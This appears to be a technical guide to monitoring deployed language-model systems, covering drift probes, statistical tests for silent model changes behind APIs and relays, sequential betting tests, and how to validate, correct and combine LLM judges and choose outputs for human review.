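*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from users' prompts as well as from the system, so either could explain a difference between May's traffic and July's. A probe set, which is a fixed set of inputs that the operator sends to the system repeatedly, helps to separate the two causes. If the answers to these inputs change by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the users cannot be the cause.

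The reverse inference is weaker. If live answers shift while the probe answers stay the same, the customers have probably changed, but the system may also have changed in a way that the probes don't test. For example, a new promotion page among the retrieved documents will affect the answer to a question about refunds but not the answer to one about delivery times.

An operator can send probes to both the complete system and the bare model, without the operator's own prompt, documents and tools, to help locate the cause of a change. If only the complete system's answers change, the cause is probably something the operator controls. If both change, the change more likely came from the supplier.

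Keeping test inputs fixed takes some care. The question "Can I return the shoes I bought on 1 May?" has a different correct answer in June than in May. A probe about an order needs a test customer whose records never change, and the refund tool must not issue real refunds during the nightly tests. The operator also has to send each probe several times because the system's answers ordinarily vary.

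### Silent changes behind a rented model

A business that rents a model usually accesses it through an API, an interface for other programs. The supplier may change what runs behind the API without notice, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Researchers have built several cheap tests for such changes, all of which use probes.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the MMD directly to text rather than to embeddings. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations, they asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and compared the continuations with those of altered versions of the models. With about ten continuations per passage, the test detected the typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%).

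They then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer models) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar, but hourly testing adds up. Later researchers estimated that running this method every hour for a year would cost $146 per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

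*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduced that cost to $0.14. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some suppliers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. These probabilities vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over a batch of requests and applies a permutation test. On deliberately altered models, it could detect a single step of additional training. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, nearly all of them in openly published models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

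Nobody has confirmed those 37 changes. The researchers asked several suppliers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The method also requires endpoints that reveal probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so.

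*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. It uses inputs for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change to the model makes no visible difference. On a tied input, the first token varies between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The operator finds these "border inputs" by trying many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ.

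Monitoring then involves sending five border inputs three times each, which costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices if done hourly. The method scored 0.9 at telling altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best competing method that also used only text, a variant of Gao and colleagues' test, scored 0.88 and cost $67. About three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints in the study had at least one usable border input.

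In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the supplier redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. The trial's rate is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that silent changes have become more common.

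Some businesses buy access through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models and could substitute a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this using the tendency of models to pick some options more often than others when asked to choose at random. Each of their five probes requests a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each probe 50 times and compares the counts with a stored record of 1,000 replies per probe from a trusted source. The auditor counts replies in the wrong format as a separate category, so an increase in formatting errors is also evidence.

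For each probe, a chi-squared test gives the probability that chance would produce counts so different. A formula then combines the five results so that one very clear difference can outweigh four weak ones. Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models, including current ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. A check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

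The most useful result for an operator is that many changes to the settings around a model set off the alarm even when the model stays the same. The researchers added a neutral system prompt, required answers in a data format or adjusted the randomness. How often these edits triggered the alarm depended heavily on the model. With DeepSeek's model, a moderate edit such as a request for lowercase answers triggered it in at least 99% of trials. An alarm from this test therefore cannot establish that a supplier has swapped the model. A relay could also recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model, which is a reason to keep probes private and make them resemble normal traffic.

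### Why constant checking breaks ordinary tests

Each of these tests compares two samples once. When nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. An operator who runs such a test on fresh data every day for 30 days therefore has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰), even if nothing changes.

Many dashboards check for changes far more often than once a day. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated running a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of recent scores every time a new score arrives, which he describes as standard industry practice. This routine raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams that never changed. On 60 streams that did change, 16 alarms came before the change.

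The operator could make each test stricter. Thirty tests at the 0.17% level have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm between them. But the operator must then decide in advance how many tests to run, and a monitoring system has no planned end. Each test also becomes less sensitive as the number of tests grows.

### Betting that the failure rate has risen

An anytime-valid test limits false alarms however often anyone looks at the data. It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose an agent fills in forms, and 2% of them normally fail the format check. A statistician who suspects the rate has risen starts with a wealth of 1. Before each form, she bets a fifth of her current wealth that it will fail. The odds would be fair if the rate were still 2%, so a winning bet returns 50 times the stake.

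If the form passes, she loses the stake, which multiplies her wealth by 0.8. If it fails, her wealth is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8. At a failure rate of 2%, the expected multiplier is

0.02 × 10.8 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.216 + 0.784 = 1,

so on average she gains nothing. She raises the alarm if her wealth ever reaches 20.

One failure brings her wealth to 10.8 at most, which is too little to raise the alarm. If the second failure comes at the ninth form, her wealth after two failures and seven successes is 10.8² × 0.8⁷ = 24.5, so she raises the alarm. If it comes at the tenth, her wealth is only 19.6 and she has to keep betting. A third failure would then raise the alarm if it came by the 21st form.

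In 1939 Jean Ville proved a limit on the probability that such a bettor gets rich, now called Ville's inequality. It applies to any wealth that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has an expected multiplier of at most 1 at every step, whatever has happened before. The probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the probability that it ever reaches an alarm set at 20 is at most 5%. If she stops as soon as she reaches 20, her expected wealth when she stops is at most 1, because no step gives her an expected gain. That expected wealth is also at least 20 times her probability of reaching 20, so the probability is at most 1/20.

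The argument holds whenever and however often she looks, so she can check after every form, stop early or continue for another month. Statisticians call a running total of evidence with this property an e-process. The guarantee also holds if the true rate is below 2%, since the bet is then unfavourable to her. It does not hold if failures come in clusters. After an outage has spoiled one form, the chance that the next will fail is well above 2%, even if the long-run rate is unchanged.

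The size of the stake determines which changes the test can detect. The multipliers 10.8 and 0.8 are the ratios 21.6/2 and 78.4/98, so this bet is ideal for a failure rate that has jumped from 2% to 21.6%. If the rate rises only to 5%, her wealth tends to shrink and she will probably miss the change. A bet designed for a rate of 4% multiplies her wealth by 2 at each failure and by about 0.98 at each success. If the rate has doubled to 4%, her wealth takes about 400 forms on average to reach 20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses a similar ratio to monitor an agent during a single task. It compares how likely a sequence of scores is for tasks that fail and for tasks that succeed, and it also raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α.

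A long quiet period creates another difficulty. After 100 successes in a row, the first bettor's wealth is about 0.0000000002, and she would need eleven consecutive failures to reach 20. One remedy is to start a new bet of 1 at every form and add up the wealth of all the bets. The total M then follows the rule

new M = (1 + old M) × multiplier.

During a period without failures, this total settles at 4. The first failure after that raises it to 54, and the next raises it to 594.

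The guarantee is now that, when nothing has changed, the average number of forms before a false alarm is at least the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 20, that average could be as low as 20 forms. An operator who can accept one false alarm in 50,000 forms sets the threshold at 50,000. Four failures in a row after a quiet period are enough to reach it.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to text and images. An operator who picks one measurement in advance may pick the wrong one, while a broad measurement such as the MMD is less sensitive to any particular change. Before each new output, the paper's method instead uses past outputs to estimate how the stream has changed, then bets that the next output will fit that estimate. The estimate can be a direction in the embeddings or a concept that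 a language model proposes.

This requires knowing what a normal output would score on the same guess, which the researchers estimate from outputs collected before monitoring began. In theory the guarantee holds only as the number of these outputs becomes very large, but 30 were enough in their experiments. On three real datasets, one from software that drafts clinical notes, the learning monitors found changes sooner than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate.

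### Change and harm

A valid alarm means that the outputs or the inputs have changed, but the change may be an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate relation. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences. In one comparison, both systems solved hardly any problems, but the distance between them was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

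The most sensitive tests reveal the least about whether a change is harmful. Tracking the probabilities of the next token after the letter "x" can detect a change far too small for any customer to notice, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. On one endpoint in that study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the supplier converts text into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their method as a cheap first check that leads to a closer investigation when it detects a change.

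The absence of an alert doesn't prove good quality either. Leest and colleagues report that, according to practitioners, some failures never appear as a detectable shift. For example, the assistant that still offers the old 30-day return period answers every probe as it did last month, so none of these tests detects the error.

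## Using one model to judge another's output

A judge model can find faults that tests for change miss, such as the outdated 30-day return period, if it has the new policy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits Zheng and colleagues (2023) with establishing the use of language models as judges. Much of the research since then concerns how far to trust them.

### Building a judge

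The operator first writes the criteria for the judging model. An instruction such as "check that the answer is helpful" leaves the model to decide what counts as helpful. A shop would do better to specify that an answer about returns must give the correct return period, say whether the customer gets money or store credit, and promise nothing that the policy doesn't offer.

The prompt contains these criteria, the customer's question and the assistant's answer, and specifies a fixed format for the verdict. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, told their judges to act as expert American physicians and to score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. They also told the judges not to guess which model had written an answer.

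Most judges also need reference material, such as the current policy, the customer's order or a known right answer. Without it, a judge can only compare the answer with what it learned in training, which cannot include last week's policy change. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reference matters. They trained small models to decide whether a question about demographic groups calls for treating the groups differently. The training made the decisions more accurate but made some of the explanations more harmful. An audit compared the explanations from before and after training to find those cases. When the audit had the right answer to each question, 72% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 81% of the real ones. Without the right answer, those figures fell to 42% and 52%.

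A judge may return a pass or fail, or a number for which the operator has to choose a threshold. The DART study shows the trade-off with a toxicity classifier, a simpler program that screened explanations before the judge read them. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest raised the share of its flags that were right from 58% to 91%, but cut the share of harmful cases it found from 91% to 37%. The right threshold depends on whether a missed fault is worse than a false alarm.

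The last step is to validate the judge by having people label a sample of the outputs and comparing their labels with its verdicts. The labellers shouldn't see the verdicts first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a shop's catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and so biased people towards it. The operator also needs fresh labels. If someone has rewritten the judge's prompt until it agreed with a hundred labels, agreement with those labels doesn't show how accurate the judge is on other outputs.

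### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Suppose that 3% of outputs are faulty, and that the judge catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. For 10,000 outputs, the counts are:

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Judge passes | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the human labels on 240 + 8,730 outputs, or 89.7%. A judge that passed every output would agree with them more often, 97% of the time, even though it would never find a fault.

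Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge better. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, which here is 240 of 300, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes, which is 8,730 of 9,700, or 90%. The judge that passes everything has a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity of zero shows that it catches no faults. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, is 240 of 1,210, or about one in five.

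Chance-corrected agreement puts the comparison into one number. The most common version is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what a judge would achieve by flagging the same share of outputs at random. Here it is 0.121 × 0.03 + 0.879 × 0.97, or 85.6%, so kappa is about 0.28. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

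Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common faults are. If half the outputs in the test set were faulty, the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a kappa of 0.70. A kappa measured on a balanced test set therefore applies to conditions that live traffic will probably never match.

### Judges against people

The human validation in the DART study is a good example of what such figures can and cannot support. Two researchers labelled 200 cases without knowing which explanation came from before the training and which from after, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge was DeepSeek-Chat:

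| | People: more harmful | People: not more harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 82 | 15 | 97 |
| Judge passed | 20 | 83 | 103 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

The judge's precision was 84.5% (82 of 97) and its recall was 80.4% (82 of 102), with a kappa of 0.66. The two people had a kappa of 0.72 with each other before their discussion. The cases the judge missed typically involved implicit harm, such as a calm explanation based on a biased premise.

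However, half of the 200 cases came from those that at least one of two judges had flagged, and half from those that neither had. In the full test set, at least one judge flagged only about 29% of cases. Weighting the two halves to match the full test set leaves precision much the same but lowers recall to a little over 60%, because most or all of the missed cases are in the larger, unflagged group. DeepSeek-Chat was also not independent, because it had written the explanations used to train the small models. GPT-4, which was independent, did slightly better on the same sample, with 87.1% precision and 83.7% recall.

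The accuracy of newer judges varies widely by task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. Against human labels on 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers. They matched the reference choice 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but averaged only 71% on 300 pairs from a dataset about safety.

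*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the most worrying result, from agents in production that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. The judge's recall was about 0.2, counted by defect pattern rather than by turn. In one batch it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. Noticing that something went wrong somewhere in a long transaction is much harder than comparing two short items, so operators should expect a judge's performance on short comparisons to reveal little about how well it checks long transactions.

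### What an imperfect judge adds

A judge can help reviewers find more faults even if four out of five of its flags are wrong. Suppose that 1,500 of the support assistant's 50,000 daily answers are faulty, and that people can read 300. A random 300 will contain about nine faulty answers, while 300 of the answers that the judge flagged will contain about 60, so reviewers who read flagged answers will find more than six times as many faults per hour.

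The judge also covers the 49,700 answers that nobody reads. If the fault rate rises from 3% to 4%, the share of flagged answers rises from 12.1% to 12.8%, which is 350 more flags a day. Chance alone rarely moves the daily count by more than about 146, so the change is visible on the first day. Detecting it from a daily random sample of 300 answers would take days. Even a judge that makes many errors can detect a change if it checks enough answers and its error rates stay the same.

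Another advantage is consistency, because the judge applies the same written criteria to every answer. When the operator changes the criteria, the judge can rescore a month of old answers much faster than a team of reviewers could. Its scores still vary somewhat from run to run, but human reviewers also differ from each other. The DART judges agreed with the human consensus almost as well as the two annotators agreed with each other.

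Finally, unlike a reviewer working through yesterday's sample, a judge can check an answer before the customer sees it, so the operator can hold back flagged answers. With the judge in this example, holding back every flagged answer would stop 1,200 faulty ones a day but delay 4,850 good ones, so it makes sense mainly for answers that could do serious harm, such as one approving a large refund.

### Recovering the true fault rate

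The judge flags 12.1% of outputs when only 3% are faulty. If the operator knows the judge's error rates, some algebra recovers the 3%. The flags come from two groups:

flag rate = sensitivity × fault rate + false-flag rate × (1 − fault rate),

where the false-flag rate is the share of good outputs that the judge flags (1 minus the specificity). Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

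= (0.121 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.021 / 0.70 = 3%.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges and credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version used here, which applies to failure rates. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

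The correction assumes that the sensitivity and false-flag rate measured during validation still hold. In the table below, the operator goes on using 80% and 10% after something has changed:

| What has changed | True fault rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Judge wrongly flags 12% of good outputs | 3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Judge wrongly flags 8% of good outputs | 3% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
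| Judge catches only 60% of faults | 3% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Faults double, and the judge catches only 40% | 6% | 11.8% | 2.6% |

When faults are rare, nearly all outputs are good, so a small change in the false-flag rate distorts the estimate more than a large change in sensitivity. Changing the false-flag rate by two points in either direction makes the estimate almost double or fall almost to zero. The case in the last row is more serious, because an update could introduce a new kind of fault that the judge seldom recognises, and the corrected estimate would then improve while the system got worse.

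Such shifts are likely in monitoring because the judge's error rates depend on the outputs, and the operator is looking for changes in those outputs. Longer answers or harder questions may draw more false flags even if the judge is unchanged. A new version of the judge causes the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies the correction to 65,704 pairs and acknowledges that this assumes constant rates across all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that reusing one calibration for several models is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

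Even without a shift, the operator only has estimates of the judge's error rates. If the 10% false-flag rate comes from 100 good outputs with human labels, its standard error is three percentage points. Each point changes the corrected fault rate by about 1.4 points, so an estimated fault rate of 3% would have a standard error of more than four points. Reducing that to half a point would take labels on about 6,900 good outputs. Without the judge, the operator could get the same precision by labelling about 1,200 random outputs and counting the faults.

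*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had this problem with one film catalogue, where the specificity was estimated from only three labelled cases and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate and a method for deciding how to divide the labelling between faulty and good outputs. A weak judge makes the corrected rate less reliable, because the correction divides by the sensitivity minus the false-flag rate. If a judge catches 30% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs, that difference is 0.2, and any error in the flag rate becomes five times as large. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing in a batch with 23 confirmed defects, so the formula could only return zero or less.

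The correction is most useful when faults are fairly common and the operator has many recent labels. For rare faults, prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the same labels.

### Order, length and a model's own text

When a judge compares several answers, their order can affect the result regardless of their quality. Researchers usually shuffle the answers for this reason, as Ansari and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues did. An operator can measure the effect by presenting each pair in both orders and comparing how many verdicts change with how many change when the same order is repeated. Much routine monitoring avoids the problem because the judge scores one answer at a time.

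The study by Ansari and colleagues is the most informative recent test of the other two biases. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones ranked higher. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places after the researchers controlled for the writer and the position, and the gain was up to three places in simulated consultations. Longer answers may be more complete, so this may not all be bias. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some long responses kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. An update that makes an assistant wordier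 could therefore raise its scores without improving its answers.

To measure how much a model prefers its own text, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller of the two Qwen models. This is a better measure than how often a judge picks its own answer, because a judge's own answer may also be the best one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and the gap was 0.97 places.

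The five scoring criteria did not cause the judges' preference for their own answers. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without the criteria, they still placed their own 1.26 places higher than other judges did. Showing the names of the models reduced the preference by 0.09 places, which suggests that judges respond to style, format or ways of reasoning rather than to a name. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the preference is measured against other judges' rankings and not against the answers' true quality. Any one judge might be right to rank its own answers higher than the others do, but it's hard to see how all eight could be.

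For an operator with a fixed pass mark, how strictly a judge scores may matter more than how it ranks answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on the five-point scale. If an operator replaced one of these judges with another and kept the same pass mark, the pass rate could change considerably.

Not every study finds self-preference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on tool calls with those of a program that checks the same calls. GPT-5.4 overstated the accuracy of its own calls by 0.012, which was within the range of its errors on four other models (from −0.024 to +0.034). A tool call leaves much less room for style than a medical answer does, which may explain the difference.

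*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for some of the earlier findings. A judge that cannot solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. The study used models of matched ability to estimate how much preference this uncertainty would produce. Subtracting that amount reduced self-preference on a set of mathematics problems by almost 99% on average, but 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Whether the cause is uncertainty or self-preference, the judge passes some of the errors the operator needs it to catch.

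### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A second check is most valuable when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, the share that both miss is

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%.

Of 1,500 faults a day, 180 would get past both checkers instead of 60. A similar problem affects a judge and the model it checks. If both learned the same wrong fact, the model will state it and the judge will pass it.

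Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard and 42% of the time on the 349-model one. Choosing wrong options at random would have produced agreement of 33% and 13%, though this is a weak baseline because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Models from the same company made more similar errors on both leaderboards. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

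Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company. A judge given a policy document can check output against more than its own answer, so this test probably exaggerates the problem for many deployed systems. The researchers recommend measuring error rates separately for each pairing of model and judge.

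Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed CAPA, a measure of model similarity that counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracies would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so high agreement alone is little evidence that two models are similar. CAPA has the same form as kappa. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

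Nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models to a set of hard questions in 14 subjects, with no answer key. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided a measure of their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because capable models resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

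In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are only a substitute for free text and that they have not shown what causes the bias. The models in both comparisons are now old.

Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors among much newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made few errors on RewardBench, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, because every good judge will appear to err on a mislabelled case. When the researchers deliberately flipped up to 10% of the labels, the correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed. This result is less reassuring for judges that are right 92% of the time, because a few bad labels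 could account for a large part of their 8% error rate.

### Making the check more independent

The easiest remedy is to use a judge from another model family. This avoids a judge's preference for its own text, but does less to reduce mistakes that models share. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different suppliers correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Changing family helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to validate labels for online shopping. Errors in that study correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

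In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open one were much less correlated, at 0.07. This is partly because the errors of a judge that is wrong a third of the time cannot correlate closely with those of one that is wrong 8% of the time. The small judges were much less accurate. On RewardBench, a vote among six leading and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different suppliers. On the safety dataset, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

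Adding more judges brings quickly diminishing returns. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the whole panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous panel is not a reason to skip human review.

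The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. These results are compatible because a vote helps most when no member is much better than the rest. An operator with enough human labels can identify the best judge and use it alone. Without enough labels, using two or three judges from different model families protects against relying on a bad one, and their disagreements help identify cases to escalate to a person.

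The best-supported way to improve a judge is to give it evidence that the first model lacked. In the DART study, supplying the right answer raised the audit's recall from 52% to 81% and its precision by 30 points. These gains were far larger than any panel's gain over its best member. An operator seldom has the right answer to a live question, but often has records that come close. For example, a judge that can see the payment ledger can check whether a "refund" reached the customer's card. The evidence must come from outside the assistant's own documents. If the assistant and the judge both use the same outdated returns page, they will make the same mistake, however different the models are.

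Narrower questions also help, though the evidence is less direct. They don't remove self-preference, which persisted under the five criteria that Ansari and colleagues used. Ansari and colleagues also cite work by Pombal and colleagues that found it even with yes-or-no criteria. But narrow questions reduce how much the judge has to notice unprompted. "Is this a good answer?" requires it to consider every possible fault, while "Does the answer promise money or store credit?" requires it to find one fact. People can answer the second question quickly and will mostly agree, so the operator can measure the judge's sensitivity to that fault. However, a judge given only narrow questions will always miss the kinds of fault they don't cover.

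## Choosing which outputs people review

The support assistant's reviewers have time to read only about 300 of its 50,000 daily answers. Reading the most suspicious answers finds the most faults, while reading a random sample shows how common faults are. Operators usually want both, so they have to divide the reviewers' time between several rules for choosing answers and then interpret the combined results correctly.

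### Random and stratified audits

In a random audit, software selects outputs at random, with probabilities the operator knows, and people review them regardless of the automated checks' results. This can reveal any kind of fault a reviewer would recognise, including kinds nobody considered when writing the judge's criteria.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If 1% of all answers were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 random answers without a fault would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A fault-free sample of 300 therefore rules out fault rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones, and 1% of this assistant's traffic is 500 faulty answers a day. After n random outputs without a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 fault-free reviews, which is ten days' work for this team, and the system may change in that time.

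A stratified audit divides the outputs into groups by topic or risk and draws a random sample from each. If 100 of 50,000 answers are about refunds above $500, a simple random sample of 300 will usually include at most one of them. The operator can instead review 30 of those 100 and use the other 270 reviews on the other answers. This finds faults in small groups where mistakes are expensive. It is no better than a simple random sample at finding a fault that cuts across the groups, such as bad answers to customers who write in Spanish when the outputs are grouped by topic.

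### Flagged outputs, disagreements and complaints

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs never see the faults that the check missed, and how many of the flagged faults they find depends on how the outputs are ranked. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares rankings when people can review only the most suspicious 5% of answers. A probe, a small classifier that uses signals inside the model, caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the model's written verdict. A business that rents its model usually cannot access these signals.

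The answer most likely to be wrong may not be the most useful one to review. According to *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can correct the fault, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. An answer with a 40% chance of giving a wrong delivery date, which would cost the shop $2, has an expected cost of $0.80. An answer with a 5% chance of wrongly promising $400 has an expected cost of $20, so a reviewer should read it first if both take equally long. However, when people could review 20% of outputs in the paper's tests, ranking by risk alone let through almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by all these factors. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error people can act on.

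Another rule is to have people review cases where the judge is unsure or where several judges disagree. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a strict version for database queries, in which the software accepts a query only if every judge on a committee approves it. Disagreements are a good way to find unclear criteria and borderline cases, but they cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

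Such shared mistakes can make up most of a judge's errors. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. An author labelled all 252, plus 252 of the 2,748 on which the judges agreed. The author sided with DeepSeek in about three in five disagreements, so DeepSeek was wrong in about 100 of them. The published agreement rates imply that both judges were wrong on roughly 150 of the 2,748. A team that reviewed only the disagreements would have missed more than half of DeepSeek's errors.

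Very confident errors are even harder to find this way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined confident errors by Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text. Three language models judged the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about half as many matches. Wrong reference labels may explain part of this overlap. If the labels are right, neither low confidence nor disagreement would have sent these cases to a person.

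User complaints do not depend on any model's verdict, so they can reveal a fault that every AI judge missed, such as the "refund" that turns out to be store credit. But complaints arrive late and cover only faults that customers notice and bother to report. Few customers will complain about an answer that wrongly favours them.

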